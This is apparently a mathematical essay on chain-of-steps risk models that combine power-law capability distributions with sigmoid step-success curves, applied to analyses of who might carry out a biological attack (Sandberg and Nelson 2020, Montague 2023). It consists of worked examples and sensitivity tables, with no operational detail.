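# Power-law actor capability and sigmoid step success in risk models, and how far the results depend on the assumptions

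## Chains of steps, unequal actors and the odds of success

A chain-of-steps model estimates the chance of a rare disaster by splitting it into steps that must all happen. For a deliberate attack, the steps might be making a plan, raising money, getting materials, avoiding the police and carrying out the plan. Some of these models also assume that a very few actors are far more capable than the rest, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with capability along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears certainty. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) combined the two assumptions in a model of biological attack. Both are much older than that paper, and neither comes from the study of attacks. People use such models because the events have seldom or never happened, so there is no record to count. The results depend heavily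 on the shapes the modeller picks for the capability distribution and the success curve.

### Multiplying along the chain

A chain of steps is one path through what engineers call an event tree. *Event tree*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the version for reactors. The tree starts with an event that challenges the plant, branches according to whether each system works, and ends in either a safe recovery or core damage. In an attack model, the relevant path is the one where the actor succeeds at every step.

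The probability of a whole path is a product:

P(all N steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step N, given all the steps before it)

The chance of completing a chain of N steps is the chance of passing the first step multiplied by the chance of passing each later step, given that all earlier steps were passed. This rule always holds. The chance at step 3, for example, is the chance among actors who have already passed steps 1 and 2, and those actors may be unusual. If the steps are independent, so that passing one makes no difference to the next, the conditions drop out, and N steps with the same chance p give pᴺ. Ten steps give a 35% chance of completing the chain at 90% each, about 1 in 1,000 at 50% each, and 1 in 10 billion at 10% each.

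### A few very capable actors

Capability, x, is a single number that represents an actor's skill, money, staff and equipment. It has no natural unit, so the models use the ratio of an actor's capability to the minimum, m, or to the level a step requires.

How widely such a number might vary depends on its distribution. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares human heights with the populations of American cities. Heights cluster around a typical value and roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. City populations have no useful typical value, and above a certain size they follow a power law. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

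In a power law, the share of actors with capability above x is

(x/m)⁻ᵃ

where a is the tail exponent. Each tenfold rise in capability cuts the share by the same factor, 10ᵃ, wherever on the scale it starts. Newman proves that no other distribution looks the same at every scale in this way. The density, meaning the relative number of actors at exactly x rather than above it, falls one power faster, as x⁻⁽ᵃ⁺¹⁾. Much of the literature quotes this density exponent, α = a + 1, and mixing up the two does real damage. With α = 2, one actor in 1,000 exceeds 1,000 times the minimum. Someone who took that 2 for the tail exponent would get one in a million.

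The exponent also sets how far the strongest actor stands above the crowd. Among n actors the largest capability is very roughly n¹ᐟᵃ times the minimum. For 10,000 actors that means about 10,000 times the minimum if a = 1, but only 100 times if a = 2. (At a = 1 and below, the average of a power law is infinite, a difficulty that belongs with death tolls.)

The table compares the power law with the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions. In an exponential distribution, the share of actors above x falls by a fixed fraction for every fixed amount added to x. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of x is normally distributed, so actors spread symmetrically around the median in ratios rather than in amounts. The table sets all four distributions so that one actor in ten lies above ten times the minimum, which requires a = 1 for the power law. For the normal and lognormal, the table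 counts only actors above the median and treats the median as the minimum.

| Distribution | Above 10 × minimum | Above 100 × minimum | Above 1,000 × minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (a = 1) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lognormal | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00008% |
| Exponential | 10% | 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 10¹¹¹ |
| Normal | 10% | less than 1 in 10⁷² | less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ |

The power law and the lognormal both have heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution, where an actor with 100 times the minimum capability practically does not exist. The lognormal is the serious alternative to the power law, and a wide lognormal can have more of its values above a given level than a power law does until far into the tail. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) use as test cases a power law with a = 1.5 and a lognormal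 whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, both cut off below the same minimum. With their parameters, 8% of the lognormal lies above ten times the minimum, compared with 3% of the power law. Above a hundred times the minimum, the shares are 0.2% and 0.1%, and the power law has the larger share only further out.

Plotting the data will not show which of the two distributions is right. Clauset and his co-authors generated samples of 100 points from each of them and from an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, the usual sign of a power law. At that sample size, their formal test also could not, on average, reject the power law for any of the three. It began to distinguish them only with larger samples.

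Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, as Newman also points out. Usually the power law holds only above some value. The "minimum" in these models is therefore the capability from which the modeller assumes a power law, and it need not be the capability of the weakest person alive.

### The step curve

The second ingredient turns capability into a chance of passing one step. The usual choice of sigmoid (the general name for an S-shaped curve) is the logistic, applied to the logarithm of capability:

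s(x) = xᵏ / (xᵏ + dᵏ)

Here d is the difficulty, the capability at which an actor passes half the time, and k is the steepness. For an actor of capability x, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (x/d)ᵏ, so doubling capability multiplies the odds by 2ᵏ. With k = 1, an actor whose capability is a tenth of d passes 9% of the time, and one whose capability is ten times d passes 91% of the time. With k = 2, those figures become 1% and 99%. When k is very large, whether an actor passes depends almost entirely on whether its capability exceeds d.

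The logistic function was first used to describe population growth. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces it to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who published it in 1838. In Verhulst's equation, growth is proportional both to the current population and to the room left for it to grow, which produces the S-shaped curve. The use of S-curves for probabilities came from toxicology. In the 1930s John Gaddum and Charles Bliss standardised the analysis of experiments in which researchers gave organisms different doses of a substance and counted how many responded. They plotted the response against the logarithm of the dose and explained the S shape by saying that each organism has its own tolerance threshold and that these thresholds follow a bell curve. In 1944 Joseph Berkson proposed using the logistic instead of the cumulative bell curve.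 The two curves nearly coincide for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, which Cramer regards as an algebraic accident.

The dose-response model also applies to attacks if we treat the actor's capability as the dose and the step as the organism. The step's tolerance then varies from one occasion to the next, for example because a guard is more alert on some days than on others. The actor passes the step when their capability exceeds its tolerance on that occasion.

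A closer match comes from school testing. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed that the odds of a person answering a test item correctly equal the person's ability times the item's easiness. If easiness is written as 1/d, this is the step curve with k = 1. On a log scale, success depends on ability minus difficulty, which is how later textbooks usually present the model.

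Rasch modelled tests in which many people answer many items. The pattern of right and wrong answers is enough to estimate abilities and difficulties separately and to check whether the model fits. Nobody has comparable data for rare attacks, so modellers can use the same formula but mostly cannot check whether it fits.

### Adding up over all actors

Suppose M actors each try once. Take a thin slice of them with capability close to x. The number in the slice is M times the density f(x) times the width of the slice, and each of them completes the chain with probability s(x)ᴺ. Adding up the slices gives

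expected number of successes = M ∫ f(x) s(x)ᴺ dx

with the integral running from the minimum upwards. If the steps differ in difficulty, a product of different step curves, s₁(x) × s₂(x) × … × s_N(x), replaces the power. Dividing each slice's contribution by the total gives the perpetrator distribution: how capable an actor is likely to be, given that the actor completed the whole chain.

Less capable actors are more numerous but less likely to complete a chain of steps. In a chain of ten steps with k = 1, an actor whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. An actor with ten times that capability succeeds 39% of the time, and one with a tenth of it succeeds about 4 times in 100 billion. But under a power law with a = 1, there are ten times as many actors for each tenfold drop in capability. Whether numbers or ability matters more depends on a, k, N and d, and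 Sandberg and Nelson study this tradeoff in their paper.

Raising s(x) to the power N assumes that the steps are independent for an actor of known capability. Across the whole population, they can still be strongly correlated. Rasch made the same point about test items. In his model, a given person's answers are independent, yet items correlate highly with one another because people's abilities vary so much. Similarly, if an observer knows only that an actor has passed the first step, the pass raises the observer's estimate for the second step because it is evidence of high capability, which it would not do if the observer already knew the actor's capability.

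Reliability engineers see the same pattern in failures. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a set of slides on probabilistic risk assessment, gives the example of two similar valves on redundant lines. Because the valves share a design, a manufacturer and an environment, they are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would suggest. In an attack chain, the shared cause is the actor's capability, which makes joint success more likely. An analyst who averages the pass rate for each step across all actors and multiplies the averages will therefore underestimate the chance of completing the chain.

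Even for a given actor, the steps may not be independent. An informer in the group threatens every step at once, and x does not capture this. In the dose-response picture, the tolerances of the different steps would then rise together instead of varying separately. Rasch also confined his analysis to static situations, in which earlier responses have no influence on later ones, and left learning for separate treatment. His analysis therefore does not cover an actor who fails, works out why and tries again. One number may also not be enough to describe an actor's capability. A group with plenty of money but no trained staff may be strong at one step and very weak at the next, and Rasch allowed that a person might need a parameter with more than one dimension.

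### Where the data run out

When the final event is rare, most actors are far less capable than the chain of steps requires. The expected number of successes then comes either from a few actors in the upper tail of the capability distribution or from many actors at the bottom of the sigmoid, each with almost no chance of success. There are few observations of either the upper tail or the bottom of the curve.

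At the bottom of the step curve, trials yield almost nothing but failures. A hundred attempts without a success cannot rule out a true rate of 3% or one of 0.3%, and over four steps those two rates differ by a factor of 10,000. The choice of formula matters here too. If the logistic with k = 1 and the cumulative bell curve have the same slope where capability equals difficulty, they agree to within half a percentage point at the 30% mark. But for an actor whose capability is a hundredth of the difficulty, the logistic gives 1% per step and the bell curve 0.2%. After four steps the gap is a factor of about 650, which experiments around the middle of the curve would not reveal. The problem is milder for very capable actors. It is hard to establish whether they pass each step 95% or 99% of the time, and over ten steps those rates give overall success rates of 60% and 90%.

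The capability distribution also has few actors at its upper extreme. In a population of 10,000 with a = 1, about ten actors exceed 1,000 times the minimum. A modeller who cannot observe those ten has to extend a curve fitted to weaker actors, and Clauset and colleagues warn that forms that are indistinguishable within the data "can differ enormously" when extended far into the tail. Even if the power law is the right form, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.1 for a tail exponent of 1 estimated from 100 actors. Within one standard error, the share of actors above 1,000 times the minimum ranges from about 0.05% to 0.2%. Choosing the wrong form causes a larger error. In the table above, the power law and the lognormal agree exactly at ten times the minimum but differ by a factor of more than 1,000 at 1,000 times the minimum.

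## The 2020 biorisk model: who would be behind an attack

Sandberg and Nelson's paper, published in *Health Security* in June 2020, has biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments in its title. More powerful biological tools are reaching more people, most of whom have little money and no staff. Sandberg and Nelson examine whether these many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater risk.

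The chain in the paper runs from an actor's intent to a biological event. A later paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), describes the chain in general terms. It starts with an intention that may be "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious", so it covers reckless and misguided people as well as attackers. The intention becomes an idea, then information, then something physical, which the actor tests and finally releases.

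In Sandberg and Nelson's model, if an attack occurs, the actor behind it is probably highly capable, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most.

The result about the likely perpetrator assumes that an event has happened, and it would be the same whether such events happened once a decade or once in a million years.

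### A worked example

Sandberg and Nelson assume that the steps are independent. One way to write the sigmoid for each step is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(g(x − x₀))

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. Here x₀ is the difficulty (d in the earlier formulas), and g sets how sharply success rises around it. This is the logistic curve again, since the formula equals 1 / (1 + e^(−2g(x − x₀))), but it uses capability itself instead of its logarithm. Each extra unit of capability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whether the actor had 2 units before or 200. The curve also never reaches zero for weak actors. With x₀ = 10 and g = 0.1, someone with no capability at all would still pass a step 12% of the time.

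Suppose the minimum capability is 1 and the density exponent is 2, so that a = 1. Half of all actors then have a capability below 2, and 10% are above 10. An actor at the minimum passes a step 14% of the time, an actor at 10 passes 50% of the time, and an actor at 20 passes 88% of the time. These values are illustrative, and the results in the table are a new calculation, not Sandberg and Nelson's. Real attackers would do far worse at every step, so the totals mean little, but the table is useful for comparing weak actors (capability below 10) with strong ones (above 10).

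| Steps (N) | Successes by weak actors, per 1,000 actors of all kinds | Successes by strong actors, per 1,000 actors of all kinds | Strong actors' share of successes | Median capability of a perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 82 | 32% | 4 |
| 2 | 37 | 71 | 66% | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 63 | 87% | 27 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 54 | 98% | 36 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 44 | over 99.9% | 45 |

Strong actors make up a tenth of the population however many steps an attack requires. They carry out about a third of successful attacks when one step is required and nearly all of them when five are.

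Weak actors overtake strong ones when steps are removed because each step stops a much larger share of the weak ones. Removing one step multiplies an actor's chance of completing the chain by 1/p(x). This factor is 7 for an actor at the minimum capability, 1.14 for an actor at 20, and practically 1 for an actor at 100. Cutting the chain from five steps to one makes weak actors' successes almost 190 times more frequent, while strong actors' successes rise by only about half.

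Going from five steps to ten almost eliminates successes by weak actors, but total successes fall only from 55 per 1,000 actors to 44, because extra steps of the same difficulty do little to stop someone who passes each one 99% of the time. A safeguard that adds such steps can therefore change who the likely attacker is without changing the total risk very much.

The table gives the median perpetrator because the mean would be infinite. At very high capability p(x) is practically 1, so perpetrators have the same tail as the population. In this example, Sandberg and Nelson's phrase "the expected perpetrator" can therefore only mean a typical perpetrator, not a literal average.

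### Why there can be two likely perpetrators

The density of perpetrators at capability x is proportional to

x⁻ᵅ p(x)ᴺ

As capability rises, the density changes, relative to its own size, at the rate

−α/x + 2gN(1 − p(x))

The negative term reflects that stronger actors are scarcer, and the positive term reflects that they are more likely to succeed at each step. The density has a peak or a trough where the two terms cancel.

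With five steps, the density of actors behind an attack has two peaks, one at the minimum capability and another at a capability of about 21, roughly twice the difficulty. The upper peak is about 23 times as tall as the lower one. At the minimum, the growing scarcity of actors lowers the density at a relative rate of 2.0 per unit of capability, while their greater skill raises it at a rate of only 0.86, so the density falls. At a capability of 10, the rates are 0.2 and 0.5, so it rises. At 30, actors already pass nearly every time, so more skill raises the density at a rate of only 0.018, while scarcity lowers it at 0.067, and it falls again.

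Whether the density has a second hump depends on the number of steps. With one step, the rarity of more capable actors outweighs their higher chance of success at every level, so the density falls from the weakest actor upwards. With two steps, it flattens briefly at x₀ and then keeps falling. An upper hump first appears at three steps, at a capability of about 17. With twelve or more steps, the lower hump disappears because the higher chance of success outweighs rarity even at the minimum capability.

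The three-step case is a warning against reading the answer off the highest point. There the peak at the weakest actors is about 1.6 times as tall as the upper hump, so the single most common capability among perpetrators is the minimum. But that peak is narrow and the upper hump is very wide, and strong actors still commit 87% of the successes. (The humps also move if one plots the density against the logarithm of capability, while the shares in the table stay the same.)

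The phrase "likely source" could mean the most common type of perpetrator or the group with most of the successes. An investigator who had no other evidence and had to guess whether the culprit was strong or weak would want each group's share of the successes. With two steps, the density peaks only at the weakest actors, but strong actors account for about two thirds of the successes.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

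Every step in the table has the same difficulty. If four of the five steps instead have a difficulty of 10 and one has a difficulty of 100, with g unchanged, about 10 actors in 1,000 complete the chain, and the median perpetrator has a capability of about 200. Removing the four easier steps barely changes either figure, because anyone who can pass the hard step almost always passes the others.

If the hard step is removed instead, 61 actors in 1,000 complete the remaining four. Success becomes six times as common, and the median perpetrator's capability falls from about 200 to 33. The result is the same whether actors skip the step with a tool, a helpful supplier or somebody else's finished work.

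So counting steps is not enough to judge how safe a chain is. If only one of ten steps is hard, the chain is, for most purposes, only as secure as that step. Sandberg and Nelson draw a similar lesson for policy, that the steps should be difficult enough and hard to bypass.

### Willingness and harm

The calculation assumes that every actor makes one attempt. Real actors differ in whether they want to try, and this may well depend on their capability. A government, for example, has other weapons and a great deal to lose. If strong actors try less often, the perpetrator distribution shifts towards weaker actors, just as it would if strong actors were scarcer.

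If more capable actors are less likely to attempt an attack, the effect on who is behind the successful ones depends on the number of steps. Suppose the rate of attempts is inversely proportional to capability, so that an actor at 100 is a hundredth as likely to try as one at the minimum. With two steps, strong actors' share of the successes drops from 66% to 16%, making weaker actors the more likely perpetrators. With five steps, it drops only from 98% to 91%. Strong actors can therefore be quite reluctant and still be the likely perpetrators when an attack has many steps, but when it has few, the answer depends on motives, which neither the sigmoid nor the power law describes.

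The calculation also gives every event equal weight, regardless of how much damage it causes. If strong actors cause more damage when they succeed, as seems likely, their share of expected harm is larger than their share of events. A single weak actor with a very destructive biological agent would be an exception, the case that most worries people who write about lone attackers.

### Montague's single hard step

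In the 2023 reply *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague of Johns Hopkins University takes the idea of a hardest step much further. Montague argues that one late step, finding out how a new biological agent would spread in the outside world, is so much harder than all the others that it decides who can succeed.

He considers only global disasters. He argues that an agent capable of causing one must spread by itself, because otherwise, like a chemical weapon, it reaches only as far as it is delivered. It must also be new to the defenders, since everything they already know about an agent helps them respond. And its maker has to develop it like any other technology, through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning.

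Montague argues that how an agent spreads depends mostly on the environment (99% or more, by his estimate) and only slightly on the agent, so nobody can work out the spread from the design alone. He compares the problem to solving Y = X + 7 without knowing X, which no mathematical skill makes possible. In his view artificial intelligence does not remove the obstacle either, because the necessary data are missing. The maker therefore has to test, he argues, since a new agent's behaviour is unknown to its maker as well as to the defenders, and every change to the design requires another test. The tests must follow one another, because each depends on the results of the last. Informative tests are large and expensive, and testing in the open risks discovery.

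Montague concludes that only a deliberate and well-resourced actor could succeed. He rules out accidents because a person could complete one round of development by chance but could not repeatedly redesign an agent without meaning to. He rules out lone attackers and very small groups because they lack the resources. States have the resources, but he thinks they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations malevolent enough to want such an agent, rich enough to develop it and small enough to escape notice. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and Rajneeshpuram, a religious commune in Oregon whose members deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning in 1984.

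In the model's terms, more capable actors are less willing to attack but more able to succeed, so the likely perpetrators are somewhere in the middle of the capability range.

Montague presents this as a correction to the 2020 paper, but he reverses its conclusion. He says Sandberg and Nelson argued that individual students and biohackers are each a very small threat but as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". Their abstract gives the opposite as the main result. Montague may have been thinking of their result for short chains, where weak actors do overtake strong ones. His account is also hard to reconcile with Nelson's later position. In an article with Rebecca Hersman, which Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson objects that the focus on individual attackers leaves states and terrorist groups neglected.

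Montague also reports that Sandberg and Nelson themselves thought one much harder step might invalidate their conclusion. In the model, such a step makes a highly capable perpetrator more likely. That would strengthen the conclusion in their abstract, though it could overturn a conclusion that weak actors dominate.

The two papers therefore agree on more than Montague suggests. Their main disagreement is about weak actors. A sigmoid model gives every weak actor some chance of success, however small, and the modeller has to add up those chances. Montague holds that weak actors were "never a meaningful threat to begin with". He infers that controls on access to biotechnology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, bring little security, because any organisation able to pay for the testing could get round them. He would focus instead on intelligence work to detect traces of a large testing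 programme.

### How far the hard step carries the argument

Montague estimates that the hard step is tens of thousands, perhaps tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. He does not derive the figure from costs, staff numbers or success rates. He supports it with the general point about complexity, that a host's genome is thousands to hundreds of thousands of times larger than a virus's, so most of what determines spread lies outside the agent. This is a reason to expect prediction to be hard, but a ratio of genome sizes doesn't translate into a ratio of budgets, so it doesn't measure how much more an actor would need to succeed.

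Taken literally, the figure may also rule out religious sects, the actors Montague worries about most. If "harder" refers to the capability an actor needs, and the other steps have a difficulty of 10, then a step 10,000 times harder has a difficulty of 100,000. Under the power law of the example, only one actor in 100,000 is that capable. For a step ten million times harder, it is one in 100 million. A religious sect seems unlikely to be among them. Montague's qualitative conclusion needs a hard step, but probably one far less extreme than he says.

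A more serious problem is that an actor might skip the test. Montague considers several ways to do so, including using a known agent whose spread is already understood. He accepts that this is possible but expects less harm, because defenders understand the agent too. This is partly a matter of definition, since he does not count someone who uses a known agent as a *biotechnological* threat. His case against access controls goes further than his argument supports. He concedes that an attacker could plausibly get at least one known agent only through biotechnology. Access controls might still help against such an agent. He also says that agriculture may fall outside his model.

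An actor could also release something untested and hope it works. Montague expects this nearly always to fail, and notes that most genetically altered organisms do not survive in the wild. That is evidence that the chance of success is small, but the argument depends on how small. The answer varies with how difficult the test is assumed to be, which complicates the argument.

In the earlier chain with four steps of difficulty 10 and one hard step, 61 out of 1,000 actors complete the four easier steps. If an untested release has the same chance q of working for everyone, those actors produce 61 × q successes by skipping testing on the hard step. If the hard step has a difficulty of 100, about 10 actors in 1,000 succeed by testing properly, and untested releases match that only if q is about one in six. If the difficulty is 100,000, testing produces 0.01 successes per 1,000 actors, and untested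 releases match that when q is about one in 6,000.

The harder Montague makes the test, the lower the chance of success an untested release needs for gamblers to become the likely perpetrators. Most of these gamblers would be fairly capable, since they have passed four other steps, but their median capability is 33, far below 100,000. To keep his conclusion at that difficulty, he would need to show that an untested release succeeds much less often than once in 6,000 attempts. He may be right, since he expects most such agents not to spread at all. But he also says that humans have very little experience of designing whole organisms. He uses this to argue against those who think an untested agent would merely spread more slowly, and it is an equally strong reason to doubt a confident estimate that the chance of success is close to zero.

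An attacker might also use an agent that somebody else has already tested. Montague defines the actor as whoever develops the agent, and notes that someone else may release it. He says a party that only releases an agent is no more potent than the developer who supplied it. That is true of the agent's strength, but receiving a finished agent also spares the attacker the hardest step. A well-funded programme might test an agent successfully, and an employee might then steal it. The attacker, quite possibly a disgruntled postdoc, would be a weak actor using a strong actor's agent. Preventing such an attack would require both watching for large testing programmes and controlling access to what they produce.

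## How the answer changes with the assumed curves

"Power law" and "sigmoid" each name a family of curves, so a modeller who has chosen both still has most of the choices to make. The calculations in this section change one choice at a time. Figures not credited to named authors are new, and come from exact formulas where these exist and from numerical integration elsewhere. As before, every actor tries once, the minimum capability is 1, and the success rates do not describe real attackers.

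### Steepness

In the worked example with x₀ = 10 and g = 0.1, strong actors (capability above 10) committed 32% of the successful attacks that needed only one step. If g rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, their share rises to 91%, mainly because weak actors succeed much less often. Per 1,000 actors of all kinds, weak actors' successes fall from 171 to 10, while strong actors' successes rise from 82 to 94 and could never exceed 100, since strong actors are a tenth of the population. An actor at the minimum capability passes the step 14% of the time when g is 0.1, but only about once in 8,100 tries when g is 0.5.

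One step at the higher steepness therefore gives strong actors a slightly larger share of attacks than three steps at the lower one, where their share was 87%. If g is very large, the step becomes a threshold at 10. Strong actors then commit every attack, and further steps of the same difficulty stop nobody else. Sandberg and Nelson link the likely perpetrator to the number of steps, but a single steep step can also make the likely perpetrator a strong actor.

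With g fixed, this curve gets steeper on a log scale as the difficulty x₀ rises. Around its midpoint it behaves like a log-scale curve with k = 2gx₀. With g at 0.1, a difficulty of 10 corresponds to k = 2 and a difficulty of 100 to k = 20. So in the earlier chain where one of five steps had a difficulty of 100, that step had both a higher threshold and a much sharper one.

Economists who study conflict choose between the same two formulas. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares them for contests in which each side commits resources. In the ratio form, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two commitments, raised to a power. This is the log-scale step curve, with the opponent's commitment as the difficulty. In the difference form, the chance of winning is a logistic function of one commitment minus the other, which is the curve with x₀ and g. Hirshleifer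 expects the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit contests with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

Hirshleifer favors the difference form partly because it means a side that commits nothing need not lose everything. In one of his examples, the side that values the prize less commits nothing and keeps 6.7% of it. That is reasonable for a country that surrenders, and Hirshleifer allows his p to be either a share of a prize or a probability of winning. It is less reasonable for a step in an attack, where the same formula let someone with no capability pass 12% of the time. Such a chance is an assumption about luck and is better stated openly. It is also hard to believe that an extra million dollars would multiply a lone attacker's odds and a government's odds by the same factor. The calculations from here on use the log-scale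 curve, s = xᵏ / (xᵏ + dᵏ).

### The ratio of tail exponent to steepness

Suppose all N steps have the same difficulty d, far above the minimum m. An actor's odds of passing a step, s/(1 − s), equal (x/d)ᵏ, and the share of actors with capability above x is (x/m)⁻ᵃ. Writing the second expression in terms of s shows that the share of actors who pass a step with probability greater than s is

(m/d)ᵃ × ((1 − s)/s)ʳ, where r = a/k

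Differentiating gives the density of s among all actors, which is proportional to s⁻ʳ⁻¹ (1 − s)ʳ⁻¹. An actor completes the chain with probability sᴺ, so among perpetrators the density is proportional to

sᴺ⁻ʳ⁻¹ (1 − s)ʳ⁻¹

If N is larger than r, this is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters N − r and r. Its mean is 1 − r/N.

The mean does not depend on the difficulty of the steps. Making every step ten times as difficult makes the perpetrators ten times as capable, so their chance of passing a step stays the same. They fail a step with an average probability of r/N, so r is the number of steps they would fail on average if they attempted all N again, whatever the value of N.

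If N is smaller than r, the density concentrates near s = 0, and the weakest actors commit most of the attacks. Well below the difficulty, an actor's chance of completing the chain grows as x to the power kN, while the share of actors above x falls as x to the power −a. When kN is less than a, the number of actors rises faster than their chance of success falls as capability decreases. When kN equals a, each tenfold range of capability below the difficulty contributes about the same number of successes.

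Take a = 2 and k = 0.5, so that r = 4, and a difficulty of 10,000.

| Steps (N) | Perpetrators' average chance of passing a step | Median capability of a perpetrator | Successes per billion actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 3.4 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 33% | 2,100 | 2 |
| 10 | 60% | 24,000 | 0.08 |

With three steps, N is below r, and the typical perpetrator is barely more capable than the weakest actor. With six steps, the median perpetrator is 2,100 times as capable as the weakest actor, a level that only one actor in 4.4 million exceeds. That fits the description "highly powered" in Sandberg and Nelson's abstract, but the average perpetrator would still fail two out of three steps on another attempt.

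"Highly capable" can therefore mean capable compared with other actors or capable compared with the task, and the 2020 conclusion guarantees only the first. Even in the ten-step chain, only about 3% of perpetrators would succeed again on a second independent attempt, so most of them were lucky. With a = 1 and k = 2, so that r = 0.5, 69% would succeed again after ten steps. A defender who assumes that anyone who succeeded once can do it again would be right about most perpetrators under these second assumptions, but about very few under the first.

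### How fast risk falls as steps get harder

When N is larger than r, the expected number of successes per actor is

(m/d)ᵃ × Γ(1 + r) Γ(N − r) / Γ(N)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When N is smaller than r, it is roughly

(m/d)ᵏᴺ × a/(a − kN)

Only the first factor in each formula depends on the difficulty, so if all the steps become harder together, risk falls as the difficulty raised to the power −min(a, kN).

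With a = 2 and k = 0.5, halving the difficulty of every step multiplies successes by 4 if there are six or ten steps. If there are three, it multiplies them by 2.7, close to the 2.8 that the rule gives for very high difficulties. Once a chain is long enough that capable actors account for most successes, how strongly the risk responds to a general fall in difficulty depends only on how many actors were just below the capability previously needed, so adding steps doesn't change it.

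The rule does not depend on the curve being logistic. In the dose-response picture, an actor completes the chain if its capability x exceeds the largest of the N steps' tolerances. If we write that largest tolerance as d/Z, where Z is a random number, the actor succeeds when x × Z is greater than d. We therefore need to know how often the product of two independent random quantities is very large.

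*Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) restates Breiman's lemma, a standard result in probability theory. If one quantity has a power-law tail and the other has a sufficiently thinner one, their product has a power-law tail with the exponent of the first. Here x has the exponent a, and Z has the exponent kN because it is large only when all N tolerances are small at once. The heavier tail therefore sets the product's exponent for any step curve that falls off as xᵏ at its lower end. If the exponents are equal, the product keeps that exponent, by a related lemma in *The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix* (2016), but in this model the risk also gains a factor that grows with the logarithm of the difficulty.

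Differences between actors also complicate estimates of uplift at a single step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for setting limits on AI systems, multiplies the conditional chances of passing each stage of an attack. If an AI model makes the first stage easier, the chance of passing it, p₁, rises, and the product rises by the same proportion. This is correct if all actors are alike, or if the help raises every actor's chance by the same proportion. But strong actors already pass most of the time, so help with one step usually does more for weak ones. Weak actors then make up more of those who reach the later stages, which lowers the conditional chances there.

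In the ten-step chain with r = 4, the average actor passes the first step 1.3% of the time (p₁). Making success at that step certain raises p₁ by a factor of 76 but raises the number of completed chains by a factor of only 1.8, because nearly all the additional actors who pass it fail at one of the nine remaining steps. An analyst who raised p₁ and left the other nine probabilities unchanged would overstate the uplift by a factor of about forty.

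### Thinner tails of capability

Suppose a step's success curve is so steep that it acts as a threshold, and a new tool halves the capability the step requires. Under a power law with a = 1, the number of actors above the threshold doubles, whether the threshold was 10 or 1,000. Under a lognormal distribution, the effect depends on how high the threshold was and on the log-spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of capability). Both lognormals in the table have a median of 1.

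| Capability distribution | Share above 10 | Multiplied by, if the threshold halves to 5 | Share above 1,000 | Multiplied by, if the threshold halves to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (a = 1) | 10% | 2 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Lognormal, log-spread 2 | 12% | 1.7 | 0.03% | 3.4 |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1 | 1.1% | 5 | 2.5 in a trillion | 100 |

Thinner tails mean fewer capable actors but a larger proportional uplift. For a lognormal with a log-spread of 1, a threshold of 1,000 is so far into the tail that a modest reduction reaches a much more populated part of the distribution. Proportional uplift is a poor measure of danger in such a case. Among a million actors, halving the threshold from 1,000 to 500 adds 1,000 capable actors under the power law. Under the lognormal, it raises the expected number from 0.0000025 to 0.00026, which is still effectively zero.

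The lognormal with a log-spread of 2 is much closer to the power law than to the other lognormal, and at a threshold of 10 its proportional uplift is even smaller than the power law's. The spread of the capability distribution can therefore matter more than which family it belongs to.

The hundredfold figure also depends on the threshold. With the log-scale logistic, halving the difficulty multiplies an actor's odds of passing a step by 2ᵏ, so it multiplies the chance of completing an N-step chain by at most 2ᵏᴺ. With k = 1, successes increase by a factor of at most 2 in a one-step chain and 8 in a three-step chain. In a ten-step chain with the same k, a difficulty of 1,000 and a log-spread of 1, the factor is about 70. When chains are short and curves are gentle, weak actors can succeed by luck, so the thin upper tail of capability hardly matters.

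### The bottom of the step curve

The logistic and the cumulative bell curve give very weak actors different chances of success at each step. Whether this changes the likely perpetrator depends on the number of steps.

Another possible shape has a floor, a chance c of passing the step by luck. If luck and ability are separate routes and either is enough, the chance of passing is c + (1 − c)s. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* combines the routes through a stage in the same way, and test designers use the same formula for questions that people can guess. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) also includes a ceiling, so that even the ablest person sometimes gets an easy question wrong. In the attack model, if a ceiling lowers every actor's chance at each step by the same proportion, say 5%, fewer attacks succeed but the mix of perpetrators stays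 the same. A floor changes the mix because it helps weak actors most.

The table keeps a = 2, k = 0.5 and a difficulty of 10,000. On a log scale, the bell curve has the same slope as the logistic at that difficulty.

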